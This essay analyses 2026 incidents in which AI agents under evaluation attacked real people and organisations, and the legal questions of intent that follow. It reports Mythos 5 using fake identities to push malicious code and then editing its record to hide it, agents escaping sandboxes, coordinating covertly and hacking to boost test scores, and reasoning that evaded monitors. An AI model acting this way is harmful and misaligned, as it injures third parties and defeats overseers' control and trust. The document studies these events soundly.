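The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running an exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

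In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

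Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to treat the exercise as impossible to solve within its rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That accurately describes the conduct, because each invented supporter was a false statement about who was speaking and could work only if the maintainer believed it.

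It is less clear whether the model took the maintainer for a real person. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters in the exercise, and bluffing a character in a game is not usually dishonest. In August, UK AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

### Changing the circumstances

One false statement proves very little about intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that writes two sentences. One coin toss determines whether the first sentence says the program will trade on insider information, and another determines whether the second says it will admit this to the user. On average, one output in four announces an illegal trade and a plan to hide it, but nothing in the program chose the concealment because of its effect on the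 user. Weighting the coins would produce more of these outputs without making any of them intentional, so repetition does not prove intent either.

Shkolnikov's remedy is to check whether a model's preference for a false answer depends on what the model gains from it. A model that has made an illegal trade in a simulation can keep its profits by denying the trade, while a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours the false answer only in the first case, the advantage is probably part of the reason. Ward and colleagues' test for intent relies on a similar comparison. In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of models, some behaviour that looked deceptive had no such mechanism behind it. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a false answer. The coin example therefore shows that evidence of deception can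 be weak, but it does not show that models never deceive.

He adds that a deceptive strategy may come from the prompt or the training data rather than the model itself. The source matters in deciding whether the developer or the user is at fault, but it matters less in deciding intent, because a salesman who reads out a script he knows to be false commits fraud even if his employer wrote it.

A falsehood can also be useful without being strategic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. If the owner is obviously sceptical and the dog keeps whining, habit is a better explanation than strategy.

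The same doubt arises over a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it when a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The summaries alone cannot show whether the model was hiding its bias from the monitor or had just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

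### A study of deception on harmless prompts

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception where the prompt gave the model no reason to deceive. They tested 16 models on 1,000 logic puzzles about invented people. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. Adding people makes the puzzle harder. The researchers measured intention and behaviour separately.

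The intention score compares two kinds of puzzle of equal difficulty. In one the chain is complete, so the right answer is yes, and in the other a link is missing, so the right answer is no. A model that is only trying to be correct should do equally well on both. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates, so zero means no preference. If a model solves 90% of the complete chains and 60% of the broken ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is about 0.41.

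Some models may be biased towards answering "yes", so the researchers also ask the reverse of every question, which swaps the right answers. A model with that bias would score 90% and 60% on the original questions but 60% and 90% on the reversed ones. The two ratios cancel out, and the score returns to zero.

The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long puzzle wrong but then answers a shorter, related one correctly in the same conversation. The researchers treat the answer to the short puzzle as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as what it chose to say. They again combine the probabilities for the original and reversed questions, this time by multiplying them and taking the square root. Probabilities of 20% and 5% would give a score of 0.10.

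Wu and colleagues accept that neither score proves deception by itself, because a model with a high intention score may be consistently mistaken, and one with a high behaviour score may be guessing when puzzles get hard. They regard high scores on both as strong evidence of deception. For most models the two scores rose together as the puzzles became harder, and larger models did not always do better.

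The results may have a more ordinary explanation. A student who loses her place in long chains and assumes that they are complete would do worse on the broken chains, which raises her intention score, but would still solve the short ones, which raises her behaviour score. Both scores would increase with difficulty, even though she had not lied to anyone. Nobody in the puzzle gains from a wrong answer, either. The study found lopsided errors that are hard to explain as obedience, but a court could not treat them as lies.

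### Replaying the attack

UK AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) varied the circumstances of an actual deception in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from those. The researchers took the notes from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tested.

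Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition affected it far more than facts about the victim did.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Mythos 5 did not try, the reason it wrote was usually a practical obstacle. When newer Claude models did not try, they mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

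Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. The gap between 60% and 8% may overstate the difference between the models, because most of Opus 4.8's runs ended early when it ran out of space for its reasoning. Still, a model that looks ordinary in one set of tests can look very different in another.

### What the model writes down

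Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. It is attractive as evidence because, unlike a defendant's later explanation, it exists before the act and can influence it. In one replay, Mythos 5 considered interfering with a public discussion on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, where a real user was active. It wrote "it's public GitHub, careful — but this is presumably staged", the kind of note a prosecutor would value as evidence if it appeared in a human suspect's diary.

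The record is often incomplete, though. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about real harm. In the other replays, the possibility of real harm may not have influenced the model, or it may have done so without the model writing it down.

Omissions of this kind are common. For the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old. Smith and colleagues thought written reasoning was a sound way to label deception in the models of 2025, but doubted that it would remain a complete solution.

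Mythos 5's reasoning also leaned towards convenient conclusions. When UK AISI asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers it relied on a sign that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though many ordinary programmers do too. In 17% it argued circularly that the target could not be a stranger because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on one. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

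Biased reasoning is harder to detect than a model's failure to state its reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made the behaviour look legitimate.

A model's answers to questions about its actions afterwards are even weaker evidence. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is asked to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10, says only that it has done so, and reveals a 7 several turns later. If researchers rerun the model from the same point in the conversation, it may give a different number each time, which would mean that it settled on the number only when it answered. Similarly, a model's explanation of why it attacked somebody may be generated only when it is asked, with no connection to whatever caused the attack.

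The wording of a question also changes the apparent result. When UK AISI asked seven models in its replays whether the attack would harm a real person, all seven consistently answered that it would, yet six frequently attacked. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and conduct clearly conflicted in just three models. A lawyer who could choose the question could strengthen or weaken the case considerably.

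### Looking inside

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, which can be recorded. Researchers then use examples labelled honest or deceptive to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the patterns in these numbers that accompany deception. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests of a Llama model, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary conversation.

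Even with those figures, a flag from the probe would fall far short of proving to a court that a particular answer was a lie. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe will probably catch it, but it will also flag about 10 of the 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in 11 is correct. Flags are still useful for deciding which conversations a person should read.

Smith and colleagues make a more basic objection, that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Some supposed examples may be reflexes, like the dog's whining. Others come from asking a model to play a dishonest character, and an actor who plays a liar isn't deceiving the audience. A prompt may also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could be sincere. If the labels are wrong, a probe that matches 99% of them may still fail to detect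 deception.

They consider several ways around this, including detecting statements that the model treats as false, without asking about its purpose. That would help considerably in proving a claim for deceit, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believed. They could also deliberately train a model to deceive, so that they know the correct label, but the model might learn only a reflex. In a well-known example, researchers trained models to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appeared, and it is unclear whether those models were deceiving anyone or only responding to the phrase.

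Anthropic already uses internal measurements to check whether its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and another AI model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

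### The lesson of the signing apes

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and co-authors, mostly at UK AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from her trainers, became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may simply have signed that there was water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was largely copying or responding to his teachers' signs.

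Summerfield and his co-authors see similar weaknesses in the AI research: researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, have too little theory about what scheming is, and readily attribute human traits to AI systems. The original July run is open to this criticism because it is a single dramatic episode involving one model. The replays are much less open to it because the researchers repeated them, varied one kind of information and compared several models.

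They do not entirely remove the teachers' influence. In a cybersecurity exercise, the instructions cast the model as an attacker, so a model that attacks may be continuing that role. This could explain hostile behaviour towards the exercise's own computers, but it explains less well why a model would attack an outsider after 16 clarifications that the outsider was real.

### Sorting the evidence

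A court would have to consider each part of the conduct separately, because a person can have one state of mind about what he is doing and another about whom it affects. The table uses the terms in their functional sense.

| Part of the conduct | Main evidence | Closest state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the malicious code accepted | Sustained effort, a reaction to being challenged, and 25 out of 25 replays | Purpose, as a means of solving the exercise |
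| Misleading the maintainer about who was writing | The false identities had no other evident use | Purpose, unless the model was playing a part to an imaginary audience |
| Risking harm to a real person, in the original run | The model called its targets "personas", for poor reasons | Recklessness if it registered that they might be real, otherwise negligence |
| Risking harm to a real person, in the replays with 16 clarifications | The notes made clear that the maintainer was real, and the model usually said so when asked about harm | Recklessness, and arguably knowledge |

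Making it clearer that a real person would suffer did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. This suggests that harming the maintainer was not the model's purpose, or even one of its reasons for attacking.

The case for knowledge rests on the model's own answers. After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. If a human suspect said this while continuing the attack, jurors would need little other evidence of knowledge. But the researchers questioned the model separately from the task, and asking about harm may have prompted a judgement that played no part in the attack. UK AISI suggests that the model's safety training may work better on direct questions than during long, difficult tasks. A defence lawyer could fairly argue that this leaves reasonable doubt about whether the model knew during the attack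 that it was harmful and outside the exercise.

Mythos 5's conduct does not fit the *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness, because the model examined plenty of evidence and misread it. The term still seems a natural description of a model that keeps finding reasons to think its victim is imaginary. But if the model actually believed that, the *Model Penal Code*'s rule would not cover it either.

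Recklessness fits better, at least where the model writes in its reasoning that the target might be real and goes ahead anyway. If it doesn't write this, only negligence fits, since any careful person would have checked. A finding of no fault would be easier to defend in the four other incidents Anthropic has investigated, because in those incidents the evaluators had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

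### A defendant that can be run again

UK AISI ran Mythos 5 through 225 versions of its decision and could also read reasoning of the kind a human suspect would have kept to himself. No court could rerun Jim Smith's drive in Woolwich to see what he would have done if he had understood the danger to the policeman.

Replays show what a model tends to do, but a court has to decide what happened on one occasion. The replays began from edited notes in a simulated setting, so they cannot show what the model was responding to in July. English judges warn jurors not to convict a person mainly because of his past behaviour, and a similar warning would make sense for replay evidence. It would matter most when the results are mixed, as they were when the model ignored the prohibition in three of 25 runs.

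A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers later asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its attacks hard to interpret. The newer Claude models rarely or never attacked but suspected a test much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' improvement.

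A human defendant's good behaviour under observation can be incriminating. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras evidently knows the limit. If a model refrained from attacking only when it detected a test, that would be evidence that it could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, and its attacks at other times would look less like mistakes. To find out whether a model does this, researchers would have to change whether it treats its situation as a test, keep everything else the same, and see whether the attacks return.

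## The 2026 AI intrusions and the gap left by intent requirements

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were responsible. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that a person who did the same thing would almost certainly face charges under American hacking law. But that law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

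### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that they took about 17,000 actions in under two days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

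OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The UK AI Security Institute published its report on Mythos 5 on 4 August. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* lists Meta among the developers with similar incidents. More of OpenAI's incidents became public later, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of code, and intrusions into Australian government websites.

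The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents all happened during evaluations, not in ordinary commercial use. That should reassure the developers' customers somewhat, but it helps the developers less, because their own staff choose the task, the safeguards and the connection to the outside world in an evaluation.

### The federal hacking law, element by element

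The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 contains several offences. The one that fits the Hugging Face intrusion most naturally has four elements:

1. Someone accesses a protected computer, which includes almost any computer connected to the internet.
2. They have no authorisation, or they go beyond the authorisation they have.
3. They do this intentionally.
4. They obtain information.

Three of these look straightforward if the agents' actions count as OpenAI's. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission and obtained confidential information. The third element is harder to establish because OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack only the computers in the test.

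Cohen and colleagues suggest that United States v. Morris (1991) supports a prosecution. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to do any damage and had tried to limit the copying. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the Act did not require him to intend the damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite Bowen v. Porsche (2021), in which a judge allowed a claim against a car manufacturer whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a customer's car.

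Neither case helps much against OpenAI, which apparently did not intend the access. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the car. Both intended the access and were surprised only by the damage.

The Act's other offences do not avoid the problem:

| Offence | State of mind about the conduct | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
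| Obtaining information | Intentional access | None specified |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | The access must further the intended fraud |
| Damage by sending code or commands | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Intentional access | None required |

Cohen and colleagues think reckless damage is the best offence to charge. They argue that a company consciously disregards a known risk if it disables a powerful model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it some connection to the internet. This is plausibly reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the damage element of the offence. The prosecutor must first prove that the access was intentional, so a company that was merely reckless about whether its agents would get out has not committed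 the offence.

### Who was aware of what

Johnson quotes a Justice Department policy that defines the third element more precisely. To charge someone under the Act, federal prosecutors need evidence that he knew, when he acted, of the facts that made his access unauthorised. The policy binds prosecutors, not private claimants, but it fairly states what it means to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It gives three different answers when applied to the model, the staff and the company.

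The evidence of awareness is strongest for the model. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". A prosecutor who found those words in an employee's messages would have little trouble proving awareness. But software cannot be a defendant, and the written reasoning of a few agents does not establish what the rest of the 700 recognized.

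Anthropic's models are a harder case even in functional terms. They had been given false information about their internet access, so they may have treated real companies as part of the exercise. A human tester who made that mistake could say, as Morissette did about the bomb casings, that he did not know the facts that made his conduct wrongful.

For OpenAI's staff, the answer depends on the timeline. Early accounts put the agents' escape on 9 July, a day or two before the attack, which would have left little time for anyone to notice. The complaint in a later lawsuit, drawing largely on reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July, then resumed the tests on 7 July.

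If someone at OpenAI understood on 7 July that the agents had already escaped once, that person knew of a serious risk, but did not know that the agents would enter Hugging Face's computers three days later. An employee who watched the intrusion and let it continue would be in a much worse legal position, close to that of the squatter who walked away from his smouldering mattress. The public accounts identify no such employee, and OpenAI named its own models as the intruders only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

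The company's awareness normally comes from its staff. A court might combine what several employees knew, as in the Bank of New England case, and conclude that OpenAI "knew" its agents could reach the internet and were willing to break rules. That knowledge would not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face. To find that intention, the court would have to treat the agents' own awareness as the company's.

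### Could prosecutors bring a case?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, came close to that approach at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee", the reports on the intrusion "would read like a criminal indictment" and would include the defendant's confession.

The substitution shows well how serious the conduct was, but it assumes what a prosecutor would have to prove. A company can be guilty of its employees' crimes, but no statute extends that rule to software. Even for employees, the rule applies only if they acted at least partly for the company's benefit. According to the complaint, as summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the agents sought data that would improve their test scores. Employees who broke into another company to cheat on their own employer's test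 would have been spoiling results the employer needed. Courts interpret the benefit requirement generously, so OpenAI might still be guilty in Ohm's imaginary case, but it could argue that the employees weren't acting for its benefit.

Ohm seems to think existing law is inadequate. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his warning that prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws against developers because legislators wrote the intent requirement with people in mind. He pointed to consumer law and civil suits as alternatives and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

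Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to all technologies alike.

Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed either. The lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as going ahead while "substantially certain the crime would occur". Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is knowledge rather than recklessness. His prediction holds whichever standard he meant, because recklessness about the access is not enough under the Act.

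Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, disagrees. He argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, he says, "we can't say that anymore." Calo partly agrees. He thinks it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that similar incidents are foreseeable now that they have begun to happen.

Kajunju is right that developers can no longer plausibly claim surprise, which matters a great deal for negligence and recklessness. But knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that this agent is breaking into this computer, just as the drinks manufacturer knows that some bottle will explode without knowing which one. His argument is much stronger when the warning is specific, as it would be if, a few days after its agents escaped, a company restarted them on the same task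 without fixing the weakness they had used. For OpenAI, what its staff understood between 5 and 7 July therefore matters more than how many other developers have had incidents.

Prosecutors could also argue wilful blindness. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), this argument is most likely to matter when a company gives a highly capable agent a broad goal and deliberately avoids asking how the agent achieves it. The firm finds intent easy to prove when a user orders the hack, and hard to prove when neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated it. Disabled safety controls and ignored warnings would make intent easier to prove in the second case. But engineers who simply had too many logs to read would not meet the *Global-Tech* test, because they did not deliberately avoid the truth.

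An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The order may change which cases prosecutors choose but, as Alston & Bird notes, it does not expand the Act.

The Act is easier to apply when a company knows exactly which systems its agent is accessing. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI-powered browser shopped on Amazon's website through customers' accounts, alleging that the browser kept doing so after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A federal judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which was on hold during an appeal at the end of July. The parties disputed authorisation, because the customers had agreed to the access but Amazon had not. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) concludes from the litigation that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts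 the website's servers. This does not help with the Hugging Face intrusion, where nobody had agreed to the access and the dispute is about what OpenAI knew.

### The California suit

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said that he would not take legal action at that time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

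LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The wording about causing access fits an AI developer better than the federal Act does because it covers a person who causes a machine to access a computer, but that person must still act knowingly.

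Section 502 lets the owner of the computer sue, but LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers. It therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a claimant to challenge a business practice that is unfair or that violates another statute. The claimant must have suffered a loss of its own. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. The argument has some support, because in 2023 the state's supreme court allowed a similar theory from a doctors' association whose staff had spent about 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face was the victim and LASST volunteered its time.

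Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST's complaint accuses the agents of "knowingly" entering Hugging Face's systems, and accuses employees or officers of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation requires a court to accept that software can know something and that its knowledge belongs to the company, while the second is an ordinary allegation about people. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's central claim is that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

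LASST also says that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving other organisations to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It objects that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. This part of the case depends least on anyone's state of mind, because a judge could find those choices unfair without finding that anyone knew about the intrusion.

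OpenAI has called the intrusion "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court had not ruled by early October.

LASST is asking for injunctions, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. If the court adopted that wording and the agents then broke into another company without anyone noticing, OpenAI could say that it had not disobeyed the order, because it did not know about the intrusion. The word "knowingly" would therefore leave the same gap in the remedy. An order requiring particular precautions, such as running these tests without an internet connection, would be easier to enforce.

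### Does section 1714.46 supply the missing knowledge?

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents acted on their own, and it relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to block that argument. The section took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

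Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI might have argued that it took reasonable precautions and that the agents' own unforeseeable choices, not its conduct, caused the intrusion. The section would stop OpenAI from escaping liability just because the agents made those choices, but it expressly allows OpenAI to dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

Section 502 is different because the claimant has to prove knowledge. If OpenAI says "We didn't know," it is denying part of the claimant's case, not raising a defence that the agents acted autonomously, even though the same evidence may support both statements. The section prevents a developer from shifting responsibility to its software, but it does not treat the developer as knowing what the software was doing.

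LASST can reasonably reply that if developers can plead ignorance whenever their agents act without instructions, the section has very little effect in cases that require knowledge, the cases where autonomy is most useful as an excuse. A judge might read the section more broadly to avoid that result. But most civil claims require only carelessness, so the section would still have plenty of effect without a broader reading. California's legislators also could have provided that an AI system's knowledge counts as its developer's, but they did not.

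Another reason for caution is that Section 502 defines crimes as well as civil wrongs, and people can go to prison for breaking it. If "knowingly" covered intrusions that no human knew about, either the word would mean one thing in civil cases and another in criminal ones, or prosecutors would gain a form of strict liability that the legislature never debated. Section 1714.46 does not affect federal criminal law.

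The section is therefore better read as removing an excuse while still requiring LASST to prove knowledge in the usual way. The complaint's allegation about employees and officers suggests that LASST's lawyers did not want to rely on the section alone.

### What the victim could recover

Hugging Face has other options in civil law, but they are narrow. The federal Act allows victims to sue only if they show a violation, which again requires intentional access. The Act also rules out suits under it for negligent software design, which is the most natural description of what may have gone wrong.

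An ordinary negligence claim would not require knowledge or intent, but California courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled against local businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak drove residents from the area, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face could answer that the agents had interfered with its own systems, and that the cost of repairing them was more than a financial loss. It might well win, but a company would have a weaker claim if an agent had only copied its confidential data.

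The gap in civil law thus comes partly from intent requirements and partly from limits on which losses count. An intrusion also has to be discovered before anyone can sue over it, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not discovered the intrusions when Anthropic reviewed its own records.

### Investigations

Public authorities have begun investigating the developers' conduct, but the inquiries on record are not prosecutions. By 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The FTC would not have to prove intent, but Hugging Face's losses are not clearly the kind of harm that consumer protection is meant to address. A deceptive-practices case would be easier if a company had made false promises about how securely it tested its models.

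A group of public-interest organisations asked Congress for an investigation in early August (Alder, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). The Senate hearing at which Ohm spoke followed eight weeks later. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general requested an injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny.

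### Proposals to change the rule

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act itself. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their bill would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the main terms of the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act:

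- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.

The rule for developers would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing they had some. Nearly every leading developer is now in the same position, so the knowledge condition would exclude almost nobody. The case would depend on whether the precautions were reasonable, which means the bill would make negligence a crime.

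That is a large step for a law that now requires intentional access. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The bill also risks the overdeterrence that worried the Supreme Court in Ruan, because a developer might stop testing whether its models can hack, and such tests are how it learns that they are dangerous. The bill would be easier to defend if it kept negligence for civil claims and required at least recklessness for a conviction. When Hawley announced his plans, he spoke of "reckless" design and deployment, which is closer to that standard.

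Other proposals focus on compensation. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could help victims such as Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it.

Strict liability, which Ohm recommended to the senators, would address the gap most directly. A company would be liable even if nobody had meant the harm and it had taken every reasonable precaution. A court could compensate a victim without deciding what an AI agent knew or finding the developer guilty of a crime.

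Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, made proposals at the Senate hearing that would be useful whichever rule Congress chooses. Roll Call reports that he recommended compulsory evaluations of models while AI companies are developing them and using them internally, which might reveal an escape before it reached anyone else. He also recommended preserving agents' written reasoning. The agents' notes about "infrastructure hacking" are valuable evidence of what the software registered, and records of who read such notes, and when, would be the best evidence of what people at the company knew.
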